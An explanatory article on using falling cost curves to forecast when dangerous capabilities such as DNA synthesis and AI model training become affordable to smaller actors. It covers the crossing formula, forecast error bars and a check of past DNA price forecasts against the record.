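# Using cost trends to time rules on dangerous capabilities

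## What cost curves are used to predict

Some of the most dangerous technological capabilities are at first so expensive that only governments can afford them, but many then get cheaper. Forecasters can extend the price trend to estimate when smaller groups or individuals will be able to afford them, and governments can use that estimate to decide when a rule or defence has to be ready.

Suppose a hypothetical capability costs $1 billion today and its price halves every year. Only a state can pay for it now. After seven years the price is just under $8 million, which a well-funded terrorist group might raise, and after fourteen years it is about $61,000, within reach of one person with savings. If the trend holds, a government that wants its rules working before a group with $10 million can afford the capability has a little over six and a half years.

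A *cost curve* records what a fixed capability costs over time. Analysts usually draw it on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps up the axis multiply the price by the same factor, so a steady yearly percentage fall appears as a straight line. Because the capability is fixed, a cost curve for computing tracks the price of one particular calculation, which has collapsed over the past ten years even though the best computer on sale may cost as much as it did then.

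The *actor budget* is the most that a given kind of actor could spend on the capability, and the *crossing* is the moment when the cost falls below that budget. Each kind of actor has its own crossing. In the example, the group with $10 million reaches it in the seventh year and a person with $100,000 in the fourteenth. Most of the worry is about *non-state actors*, which are people or groups acting without a government's resources, such as a criminal gang or one person acting alone.

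### From a falling price to harm

A forecaster who uses a cost curve to predict harm has to reason through five steps: the cost falls, it comes within an actor's budget, the actor acquires the capability, the actor uses it, and the use does harm. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar chain for AI, from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to wider impact. In its example, a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails tailored to a company's staff. Sending the emails is the use, and getting into the company's files is the initial harm. The wider impact comes later, if the criminal sells an arms manufacturer's secrets to a foreign state.

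Any of these steps can fail. Prices can stop falling, or fall more slowly than before. The budget estimate can be wrong, since gangs and terrorist groups do not publish accounts. An actor with enough money may still not acquire the capability, because suppliers refuse the order or the work requires *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in writing. Someone who has the capability may not want to use it. An attack may also do little harm if the target is prepared. The company in the email example could train its staff to spot the fraud and let only a few of them open the most sensitive files.

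The spread of nuclear weapons has depended partly on how hard they are to acquire. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that seventy-three years after Hiroshima only nine states had them and, as far as anyone knows, no non-state actor ever had. He partly credits treaties and other efforts to prevent their spread. But a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Because price and controls both limited the spread, nobody can tell from this record how long price alone would have done so.

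A cost curve is evidence only about the fall in cost and the crossing, not about later steps in the chain. The crossing date is when an actor could first afford the capability. The *diffusion lag* is the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its use by a wider class of actors. It can last for years past the crossing if the necessary skill is scarce, or end before the crossing if someone steals the capability or gives it away.

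### DNA synthesis and AI models

Much of the writing on this subject concerns two technologies. One is DNA synthesis, which builds DNA from chemicals to match a written sequence, whereas living things copy DNA they already have. A customer typically sends the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Price is usually measured as the cost per base, or one "letter" of the sequence. Researchers order synthetic DNA for work on medicines and crops, and the danger is that a customer might order genetic material from a pathogen. *Synthesis screening* means that suppliers check their customers' orders and identities. Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored providers sell synthesis as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a synthesis machine. How long this arrangement could last would depend partly on the price of the machines.

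An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers set these numbers by processing vast amounts of data. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that training takes more computation than any other part of development. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or perform a task, and many copies can run at once.

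Researchers count computation in *FLOP*, each of which is one arithmetic operation. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) models how long the biggest spenders stay well ahead of a developer with a fixed budget. It assumes that a dollar buys about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so $1,000 buys about 10²⁰. A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation above which a legal duty applies to a model or a machine. Computation appeals to regulators because it needs hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips, which a government can detect and keep from particular buyers, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to share.

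The *frontier* consists of the most capable AI models at a given time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that training one of them may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. Training and running therefore have separate cost curves, which can fall below a given threshold years apart.

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how fast the cost of training to a fixed level of performance can fall. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train it cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic advertised the same performance for a tenth of the price. Two data points, one of them a vendor's offer, make a poor trend line, but the causes of the decline are well known. Chips do more work per dollar, and better algorithms reach the same result with less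 computation. How much the algorithms contribute is uncertain, with the estimates that Barnett collects ranging from a threefold to a sixtyfold cut in the necessary computation each year.

An actor who can copy a finished model does not pay to train it. An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Models can also be copied after a leak. Bernardi and colleagues recall that when Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, the weights leaked online within a week. For actors who can copy a model, the relevant curve is the cost of running it, so a crossing date based on training costs will be too late.

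### Time to restrict and time to prepare

A government can use a crossing date by comparing it with its *lead time*, the time from deciding on a rule or defence to having it in force and working. Arms control offers some slow precedents. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination in labour markets and AI governance, notes that large-scale chemical warfare began in 1915, that the Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in 1925, and that the Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came in 1968, twenty-three years after the first use of nuclear weapons. These intervals are a loose guide to lead times because they start from the weapon's use, not from a decision to regulate it. In both cases, governments could also learn from seeing the weapon used. The paper conjectures that AI will allow less time.

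The *governance window* is the time between the first sign of a capability and its spread to actors whom rules can no longer reach. A rule that takes longer than this to put in place will come too late. The harm from a late start depends on the kind of response, so it helps to separate the window for restricting access from the window for preparing defences.

Restricting access to a capability works while the actors who could obtain it are few enough, and large enough, for a government to license them or turn them away. As costs fall, smaller and smaller actors can obtain it. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a rule tied to a fixed level of AI capability would therefore cover a growing number of actors, perhaps eventually including private citizens, which they consider both impractical and undesirable. According to Barnett, if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous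 model, governments could probably no longer control AI by controlling computation. Barnett also considers both algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse, so governments may not regain the ability to restrict access once they lose it.

Defences have a different deadline from restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues use the word *adaptation* for measures that reduce the harm from a capability while taking its spread as given, by making misuse harder, blocking attacks or limiting the damage afterwards. Ideally such measures are ready before the capability reaches anyone who would misuse it. Missing that deadline is bad, but a vaccine or software fix that arrives late still protects people from later attacks, whereas a licensing rule does little once everybody has the capability. Bostrom similarly describes periods of vulnerability that end when protection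 becomes reasonably affordable, or may never end if no protection is possible.

Restrictions can also give society time to prepare defences. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the effectiveness of society's protective measures depends on the time between a laboratory disclosing a dangerous capability to governments and the capability spreading to malicious or irresponsible actors. On that view, a restriction that delays the spread by only two years is still worth having if someone uses the time to work on defences. Some policy writers call this interval an adaptation buffer.

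### Where the idea came from

The best-known cost curve comes from the chip industry. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, was writing largely about money. Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that packing more components onto a chip lowers the cost of each one, up to the point where too many chips come out faulty. In 1965 the cheapest design had about 50 components. That number had been doubling roughly every year, and Moore expected it to go on doubling for at least ten years, to 65,000 in 1975. He also expected the cost per component to fall to a tenth by 1970, which works out at about 37 per cent a year. (Moore's own "cost curve" plotted cost against the number of components at a single date. The curves in this field plot cost against time.)

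Chip History's *Moore's Law 101* recounts that the industry had kept up the yearly doubling by 1975, but that Moore then predicted a slowdown to one doubling every two years, and that the average since has stayed close to that. The revision makes a large difference when using the trend to predict when a threshold will be crossed, because a thousandfold improvement takes about ten years at the first pace and twenty at the second.

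Around 2000 the physicist Rob Carlson brought the method into biology by plotting the cost of reading and writing DNA. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky offered a darker version, a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the "minimum IQ necessary to destroy the world" drops by one point every 18 months. The numbers are a joke, but he did argue that computing power can substitute for understanding. Natural selection produced intelligence by brute force, without any understanding, and better hardware reduces how much a programmer needs to know to build an AI. He thought cheap computing gives no comparable help in making the AI safe. His law describes a fall in the skill required, which a record of prices does not measure. He could imagine rules that controlled a few extremely expensive machines, but he did not expect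 them to hold AI back for good, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop".

Bostrom set out the general theory in a 2019 paper. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom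 counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

The variant closest to cost curves is Bostrom's "easy nukes", in which a weapon becomes so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual is very likely to bring about devastation. The more damage one incident does, the less easy the weapon has to be before the world is in trouble, so a forecaster should start worrying at a larger actor budget for a more destructive weapon. But in Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists in the 1930s discover that a bomb needs only glass, metal and a battery, and it goes from impossible to cheap at once. No price history would have given warning. Cost curves are useful for capabilities that already exist at a high price and gradually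 get cheaper.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a more basic doubt in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. People often warn that guns, germs, computer hacking and the like allow ever smaller groups to do ever more damage, but Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing this trend for any of these harms. Price records for DNA and computation only partly answer this objection, because they track ingredients rather than damage.

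## Calculating a crossing date and its uncertainty

To calculate a crossing date, a forecaster needs to know what the capability costs today, how much the actor could spend, and how fast the cost is falling. The calculation is simple, but many of the possible errors come earlier, when the forecaster decides what to price.

### Deciding what to price

Some capabilities are defined too vaguely to price. A specialist could quote a price for recovering one key of a stated length within a month, but not for "breaking encryption". A usable definition states the result, the quality required and the time allowed. It also accounts for failures, since a method that works one time in five needs about five attempts per success.

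The definition must then stay the same while the technology changes. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat keeping it the same as a problem throughout technology forecasting. Electricity is easy to compare across decades because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy, but televisions have improved so much that the price of "a television" hides most of the progress. Forecasters also correct for inflation by converting every cost, and the budget, into the money of a single year.

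The cost should cover the whole task, including the parts that are not getting cheaper. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) splits the cost of wind and solar electricity into components, using records from more than 60 countries. Wind turbines have become about 4 per cent cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. If both trends continue, wind electricity will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, which a forecast based on turbine costs alone would miss. Solar panels and their installation have both been getting about 12 per cent cheaper a year, and the same method puts solar electricity at about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050.

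The price a buyer pays for something can also diverge for years from what the producer spends to make it. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) explains that aircraft production costs fall as a manufacturer gains experience, so a manufacturer may sell its early planes at a loss, partly to gain that experience and partly to push rivals out of the market. A forecaster who saw only those prices would underestimate what the planes cost to build. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) warn in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* that using prices in place of costs biases the results whenever the two change at different rates. Most forecasters use prices anyway because companies seldom publish their costs.

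A crossing date should be based on what the actor would have to pay, which is the price if someone sells the capability and the cost of making it if nobody does. If there is a seller, it also helps to know their costs. A price well below cost may rise when the seller runs out of money or rivals, and a price well above cost may drop suddenly when a competitor arrives.

Prices also vary from place to place. Baumgärtner and Farmer report that Chinese solar panels cost about a sixth as much as panels in protected markets such as Japan. If prices fall by 12 per cent a year, a sixfold gap equals about fourteen years of decline. The forecaster should use the lowest price actually available to the actor in question.

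### The crossing formula

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

crossing time in years = ln(C / B) / μ

where C is the cost today, B is the actor budget and μ is the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of the cost. Taking logarithms turns repeated division into repeated subtraction, so the formula simply divides the distance left to fall by the distance covered each year. A cost that halves every year has a μ of ln 2, or about 0.69. One that falls threefold has a μ of ln 3, or about 1.10.

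In an invented example, a capability costs $10 million today, the actor budget is $100,000, and the cost falls threefold a year. The cost has to fall by a factor of 100, so the crossing comes in ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years. It would come in 6.6 years if the cost halved each year, and in 2.0 years if it fell tenfold each year.

The crossing date is more sensitive to the rate than to the other two numbers. If the true budget is $1 million instead of $100,000, the crossing in the threefold case comes 2.1 years earlier. A tenfold mistake about today's cost moves the date by the same amount. That shift is modest for such a large mistake, but it grows when costs fall more slowly. If costs halve every year, a tenfold mistake moves the date by 3.3 years.

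Even a small part of the cost that never falls can delay the crossing or prevent it. Suppose that $50,000 of the $10 million pays for labour whose price stays the same. The rest of the bill then has to shrink to $50,000 before an actor with $100,000 can afford the whole task, which delays the crossing from 4.2 years to 4.8. If the fixed part is $200,000, only 2 per cent of today's bill, the same actor never reaches the capability. This would be hard to detect in the early record, because total cost would fall almost threefold a year until the fixed part became a large share of it.

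### Putting error bars on the date

Costs do not fall by the same factor every year, so Farmer and Lafond model them as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so after a year of unusually slow progress, the forecast starts from the higher-than-expected cost, with no expected return to the old trend line.

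A line fitted through the whole record may pass well above or below the latest observed cost. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest cost and project it forward at the average yearly rate of change. They found this more accurate on average than the fitted line, especially over short periods.

The variance of the forecast of log cost is then about

σ²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes in the record, and σ is the standard deviation of those changes around their average. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the true drift. The second, τ²/m, comes from having estimated the drift from a short record. With eight yearly changes, the two terms are equal eight years ahead. Beyond that, most of the variance comes from not knowing the slope.

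In the invented example, let σ be 0.5 and m be 8. A σ of 0.5 means that the cost in a typical year differs from its expected value by a factor of about 1.6, so an expected threefold fall might turn out to be 1.8-fold or 4.9-fold. At 4.2 years ahead, the standard deviation of log cost is about 1.26. Dividing by the yearly fall in log cost, 1.10, gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 years for the crossing date.

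| Yearly fall in cost | Crossing | Standard deviation, with σ = 0.5 and m = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 1.2 years |
| Tenfold | 2.0 years | 0.3 years |

The forecaster can also estimate the chance that the cost will be under budget in a given year. In the threefold case, the chance is about 10 per cent after three years, 73 per cent after five and 89 per cent after six. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side because uncertainty grows with time. These figures slightly understate the risk, because the cost may fall below the budget and rise above it again before the date in question.

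Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from the data available at a past date and comparing the forecast with what happened. They began with 66 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and household goods, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost.

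The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, apparently because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for how far one year's shock carries over into the next. With a value of 0.63, which they chose because it fitted, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at almost every horizon. Estimating the parameter separately for each technology gave an average of only about 0.25, and they leave open whether the model is right in detail.

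Lafond and colleagues' shortcut for long records and distant forecasts is to multiply the variance by (1 + ρ)²/(1 + ρ²), which is 1.9 when the carry-over, ρ, is 0.63. The full correction is smaller for a short record like the invented one, where it raises the standard deviation from 1.2 years to about 1.5. Estimating σ from the same eight changes also multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which brings the figure to about 1.7 years. That last factor becomes infinite when m is 3, so four years of prices are too few for this kind of error bar.

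The choice of σ is also questionable. Across the 53 technologies, costs that fell faster were also more erratic. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest and had a σ of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves to this pattern. For a cost that falls threefold a year, one curve gives a σ of about 0.54 and the other about 0.85. With a σ of 0.85, the simple formula gives a standard deviation of about 2 years instead of 1.2. A fast trend therefore may not give a precise date, although the last row of the table seems to suggest that it does.

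The hindcasts also slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies by looking at each one's whole record, including years that a forecaster in the middle of it could not have seen. They might have excluded a technology whose cost fell for six years and then climbed back. They did exclude nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, point out that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies stay roughly constant. A forecaster should therefore check that there is a trend before extending it. The invented example passes this check easily, with an average yearly fall about six times its standard error.

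The method also applies to energy planning. With 33 yearly changes in the cost of solar panels, an average fall of about 10 per cent a year and a σ of 0.15, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5 per cent chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. They also calculated when panels would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and stayed at that price. The expected time was about 11 years, which the crossing formula gives when the rival's price replaces the budget.

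### Does cost follow time or production?

So far the forecast has depended only on time. Researchers in this field call any steady exponential fall in cost over time "Moore's law", whether or not it involves chips. An older rule relates cost to production instead. In a 1936 study of aircraft, Theodore Wright observed that unit cost fell by a constant percentage every time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubled. This is *Wright's law*, and a graph of cost against cumulative production is called an experience curve or learning curve. Early studies suggested a fall of about 20 per cent per doubling. Lafond and colleagues find 23 per cent for solar panels.

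In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared how well six proposed cost laws would have predicted past costs for 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, with the time trend close behind. A model that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the final comparison. Lafond and colleagues later compared Wright's law with the time trend on 51 products, and again Wright's law did only slightly better.

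The two rules perform alike because production usually grows exponentially too. If production doubles every three years, for example, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by that percentage every three years. For solar panels, the log of cumulative production grew by 0.32 a year, and log cost fell by 0.38 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives a yearly fall in log cost of 0.12, the same as the time trend.

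Wright's law, which ties cost to cumulative production, and the time trend give different forecasts when production speeds up or stalls. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that if solar and wind kept expanding at their current rates, they would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036, so the expansion has to slow. Solar electricity would then cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Wright's law, compared with $8 if the time trend holds. They consider it still an open question which rule forecasts better.

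Whether production or the passage of time drives costs down affects whether policy can change the date a dangerous capability crosses the threshold. If production lowers costs, a rule that shrinks the market also slows the fall in price, and a commercial boom speeds it up. If costs fall with time regardless of production, neither has any effect. The correlation between production and cost cannot show which explanation is right, because low prices also cause people to buy more. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) avoids this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when demand came largely from the war rather than falling prices. It finds that production experience and a general trend over time both lowered costs, by roughly similar amounts.

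Suppose that half the yearly fall in the invented example came from growing production, and that this growth stopped tomorrow. The yearly fall in log cost would drop from 1.10 to 0.55, and the crossing would move from 4.2 years away to 8.4. A time trend is still usually the more practical choice, because Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, and for many capabilities nobody counts how often they have been used.

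Later comparisons have mostly favoured both rules over expert judgement and more elaborate models. Way and colleagues applied a version of Wright's law with error bars to past data on solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water). When the forecasts used the amount of each technology that was actually installed, most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95 per cent range. Forecasts for electrolysers, which had a short and erratic record, were less accurate. Way and colleagues also collected 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of solar installations would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 per cent a year and none reached 6 per cent, but the cost actually fell by 15 per cent a year. A cost takes about 26 years to halve at 2.6 per cent a year and a little over four years at 15 per cent.

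*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checked expert and trend-based forecasts against the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The trend-based ranges contained the true cost much more often. According to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, the central trend-based forecasts were also closer for five of the six, over periods of ten years at most. But every method underestimated progress for almost every technology. A forecaster who made the same mistake about a dangerous capability would expect the crossing too late. Correcting for this automatically would be rash, though, because costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than Farmer and Lafond's longest-range forecasts predicted.

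Experts may be more useful when there is little cost data to extrapolate from. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than predicting costs. Researchers then look up how quickly costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. Tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the method gave cost ranges that overlapped with the actual costs by 83 to 100 per cent. Nobody has shown that it works for weapons or software, but it gives a plausible range for how quickly a new capability's cost will fall when the alternative is to extrapolate from two data points.

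### What the error bars leave out

The formula assumes that costs will keep changing at the same average rate and vary around it about as much as they have in the past. Farmer and Lafond's data include several breaks in trend, which their wider error bars partly reflect. But those error bars reflect average errors across many technologies, and a break in one technology's trend can be much larger. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) warns that any mathematical description of costs is likely to fail when the technology changes substantially. DNA prices, for example, may follow one trend under one manufacturing method and another under its successor. A forecaster who knows that a replacement is coming should calculate a separate crossing date for it.

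Even without a break, the choice of model can move the date. *The structure of technological learning* examines this for electrolysers. A forecaster has to decide whether experience with one design also makes other designs cheaper, and whether learning in one country spreads to the rest. Different defensible answers lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed learning rate. Ordinary error bars leave out this uncertainty because the forecaster calculates them after choosing a model. The simplest remedy is to run several models and publish the date from each.

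Uncertainty about the budget is easier to include. If the forecaster thinks that $100,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the standard deviation of the log budget is about 1.10. Adding its square to the variance of log cost raises the standard deviation of the crossing date in the invented example from 1.2 years to 1.5. This calculation still treats the budget as one fixed but unknown amount. A group that finds a rich sponsor has a different budget, so the forecaster should calculate a separate crossing date for it.

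The largest forecast errors can come from a cheaper route that nobody has priced. Suppose that another way to get the same capability costs $1 million today and also gets three times cheaper every year. It crosses the $100,000 budget in 2.1 years. The original calculation gave a crossing that early a chance of less than 1 per cent, and nothing in the first route's price record would have revealed the second route.

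The forecaster should calculate a crossing date separately for each known route, and the actor needs only one route to become affordable. If two independent routes each have a 50 per cent chance of being under budget after 4.2 years, the chance that at least one is under budget by then is 75 per cent. After three years the chance is 19 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for a single route.

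## Checking the DNA synthesis forecasts against the record

Forecasters have extended trends in the price and speed of DNA synthesis for more than two decades, so some of their forecast dates have passed. One man collected the best-known data by telephoning laboratories.

### Carlson's data and his 2003 forecast

Rob Carlson started collecting figures in the summer of 2000, when he was a research fellow at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley and needed them for an essay on biotechnology in 2050. In a 2022 blog post, he recalls that they were hard to find. He asked researchers to estimate roughly how much time and effort their work took, and searched journal articles and technical notes for data on instrument performance. He gathered the later data in much the same way, and says he would be delighted if someone with more resources built a better set.

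The data is patchy. Carlson's price table has no figure for gene synthesis between 2003 and 2006. It also shows the price of sequencing, or reading DNA, dropping a thousandfold between 2014 and 2015, with no change in the two years before or after. That looks more like an error, or a change in what he was pricing, than a real fall.

Carlson published the curves in 2003 in *The Pace and Proliferation of Biological Technologies*, a paper in the journal *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*. Besides prices, he tracked productivity, the number of bases one person could read or write in a day with commercial instruments. The paper forecast that by 2010 one person could read or write 10¹⁰ bases a day, about three times the length of the human genome. One of the journal's reviewers complained of being "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially", and Carlson replied years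 later that his paper was the first to collect such data.

Two years after the paper came out, Carlson wrote in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology* (2005) that the plots were meant to give a sense of how technology was raising productivity in the laboratory, "rather than to provide a quantitative prediction of the future". He was not proposing a Moore's law for biology. He thought biology should change much faster than chip-making because it is cheap, whereas the pace of chip-making depends on how companies plan and finance factories that cost billions of dollars. He guessed that the curves were a lower bound on how fast productivity would improve.

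Still, the 2003 paper gave a number and a year, and the half of the forecast about reading DNA came true. Carlson's table puts reading at about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bases per person per day in 2010, and it has risen much further since. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) describes a machine that can sequence more than 30,000 human genomes a year, reading each one 30 times for accuracy. That is roughly 7 × 10¹² bases a day, and starting a run takes a person about an hour.

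The half of the forecast about writing DNA failed, at least for machines that anyone could buy. The last figure in the table is 2.5 million bases a day in 2007, 4,000 times below the forecast 10¹⁰. Writing would have had to get about 16 times faster every year to reach that by 2010. It had improved by about 66 per cent a year over the previous decade, and at that pace it would have reached 10¹⁰ in about 2023.

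Nobody outside the industry can tell whether DNA synthesis productivity matched the forecast, because the public record stops three years before the forecast came due. According to Carlson's 2025 update, manufacturers have released no new synthesis instruments or relevant performance figures since 2008. Synthesis instruments had proved hard to sell, and the surviving suppliers sold DNA instead. Carlson is sure that companies have made their private machines much more productive, but they do not publish the results. This gap matters because a forecaster concerned with misuse would care more about writing DNA than reading it.

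### Extending the price of genes

Carlson's longer price record shows that the price of synthetic genes fell from $12 a base in 2001 to 39 cents in 2009, or about 35 per cent a year. A forecaster who extended that trend from 2009 would have expected about 1.3 cents a base in 2017 and 0.04 cents in 2025.

Carlson recorded 2 cents for 2017. The forecast was therefore only about one year early after eight years, which is very good for this kind of exercise. But the price had not followed the trend along the way. By 2014 it had reached only 15 cents, more than three times the forecast for that year, and a forecaster who checked then would have called the method a failure. The price then fell fivefold in two years.

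By 2025 the forecast was badly wrong. In July of that year, the supplier Twist Bioscience advertised gene fragments from 7 cents a base. That was about 170 times the price predicted by extending the trend, which had put the price at 7 cents in 2013.

The forecast is still wrong if it starts in a different year. The table below shows the calculation from four starting points, each using the average yearly fall since 2001 and the latest price in Carlson's table.

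| Forecast made in | Yearly fall since 2001 | Forecast for 2017 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 42% | 0.18¢ | 0.002¢ |
| 2009 | 35% | 1.3¢ | 0.04¢ |
| 2014 | 29% | 5.5¢ | 0.37¢ |
| 2017 | 33% | – | 0.08¢ |
| Price found | | 2¢ (Carlson) | 7¢ (Twist, list price) |

The 2017 forecast was less accurate than the 2014 one because it started from an unusually low price, even though it drew on the longest record and covered only eight years.

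Farmer and Lafond's error bars would have given some warning. The yearly changes between 2001 and 2009 have a standard deviation of about 0.29 in log price, though this comes from only five intervals. With that figure, the simple formula gives a 95 per cent range for 2025 with an upper limit of about 2 cents. Doubling the variance, which roughly corrects for good and bad years coming in runs, raises the limit to about 10 cents. The wider range includes the real price, but it also extends down to about two millionths of a dollar, so it would be little help to anyone trying to time a rule.

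### Comparing like with like

Part of this miss may come from comparing different products. If Carlson's 2 cents in 2017 and Twist's 7 cents in 2025 measured the same thing, the price of DNA would have more than tripled, and there is no other sign that it did. Carlson uses price surveys and industry interviews, so his figure may reflect discounts on large orders, while Twist's is a list price, which is what an ordinary customer pays. The list price is probably the better guide to what a small group trying to avoid attention would pay.

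The product in Carlson's series also changed. His 2014 *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves* gave about 15 cents a base as the lowest price for one supplier's longer DNA fragments, and his table has the same figure for genes that year. Carlson pointed out that buyers of the fragments paid less partly because they got smaller pieces and had to do the rest of the work themselves. Some of the apparent fall in price therefore came from customers doing work that suppliers used to do.

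The cleanest comparison uses one company's prices for the same two products. Twist Bioscience's 2020 prospectus, *Synthetic biology products*, listed finished, checked genes of up to 1,800 bases at 9 cents a base and an unchecked version at 7 cents. In November 2026, the entry prices on the company's *Gene Synthesis* page were still 9 and 7 cents. If the old trend had held, they would have fallen by about 92 per cent. The unchecked product did improve, with one error in 7,500 bases instead of one in 3,000, and delivery in two to four working days instead of six to nine. Inflation has also lowered the real price. Customers therefore get more for their money than in 2020, but far less than the twelvefold gain the old trend implied.

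Other suppliers charge similar amounts. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found four companies advertising entry prices of 7 to 15 cents per base in August 2026, with a median of 11 cents.

The 2009 forecast of $0.0004 a base was for genes. Comparing it with the price of oligos, the short strands from which manufacturers build genes, would make it look more accurate than it was. The newest way of making oligos, in tiny volumes on arrays, is extremely cheap. Carlson's 2025 update reports industry claims of $0.00001 to $0.001 a base for this method, a range that includes the forecast.

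Suppose a government had decided in 2009 to have a rule ready by the time genes cost 1 cent a base. The crossing formula would have given 2017 or 2018 as the date, but list prices were still above 1 cent a base in late 2026.

### Why the price stopped falling

In the 2014 post, Carlson wrote that prices had "stopped falling precipitously" and that the data contradicted claims of an exponential fall. Rent, insurance and labour now cost more than the materials, so cheaper chemistry alone could no longer cut the price by much. He did not expect oligos to get much cheaper until somebody replaced the human labour or the underlying chemistry, and he had seen no new chemistry close to market. Oligos made by the older method, on columns, cost 8 cents a base in 2009 and 5 cents in 2017, a fall of only about 6 per cent a year. As with the wind farms in Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, one part of the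 cost had nearly stopped falling. Genes could become cheaper per base than these oligos only if manufacturers changed their method, which many did by moving to arrays.

Carlson also writes that the price per base has often been below the cost of making it. Some companies sold at a loss to attract customers for other services, or to keep their factories busy enough to serve their own projects. Others went bankrupt. *Harnessing DNA Synthesis to Develop Rapid Responses to Emerging and Pandemic Pathogens* (2011) counted 39 companies offering complete gene synthesis and forecast that prices would fall throughout the decade. By 2022, according to Carlson, most of the companies that had ever offered DNA or gene synthesis as a service no longer existed.

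Demand did not expand the market for synthetic DNA as it had for chips. Each new generation of electronic devices needed more transistors, so chip-makers could sell more of them as they got cheaper. A company that uses synthetic DNA to develop a product may order many versions while it experiments. But Carlson explains in *On DNA and Transistors* that once the company has put the final sequence inside a production organism, the organism copies the DNA as it grows, so the company doesn't need to order more. Customers bought more bases over the years, but the price fell about as fast as orders grew. As best Carlson could tell in 2022, the total value of the market had hardly risen in ten years.

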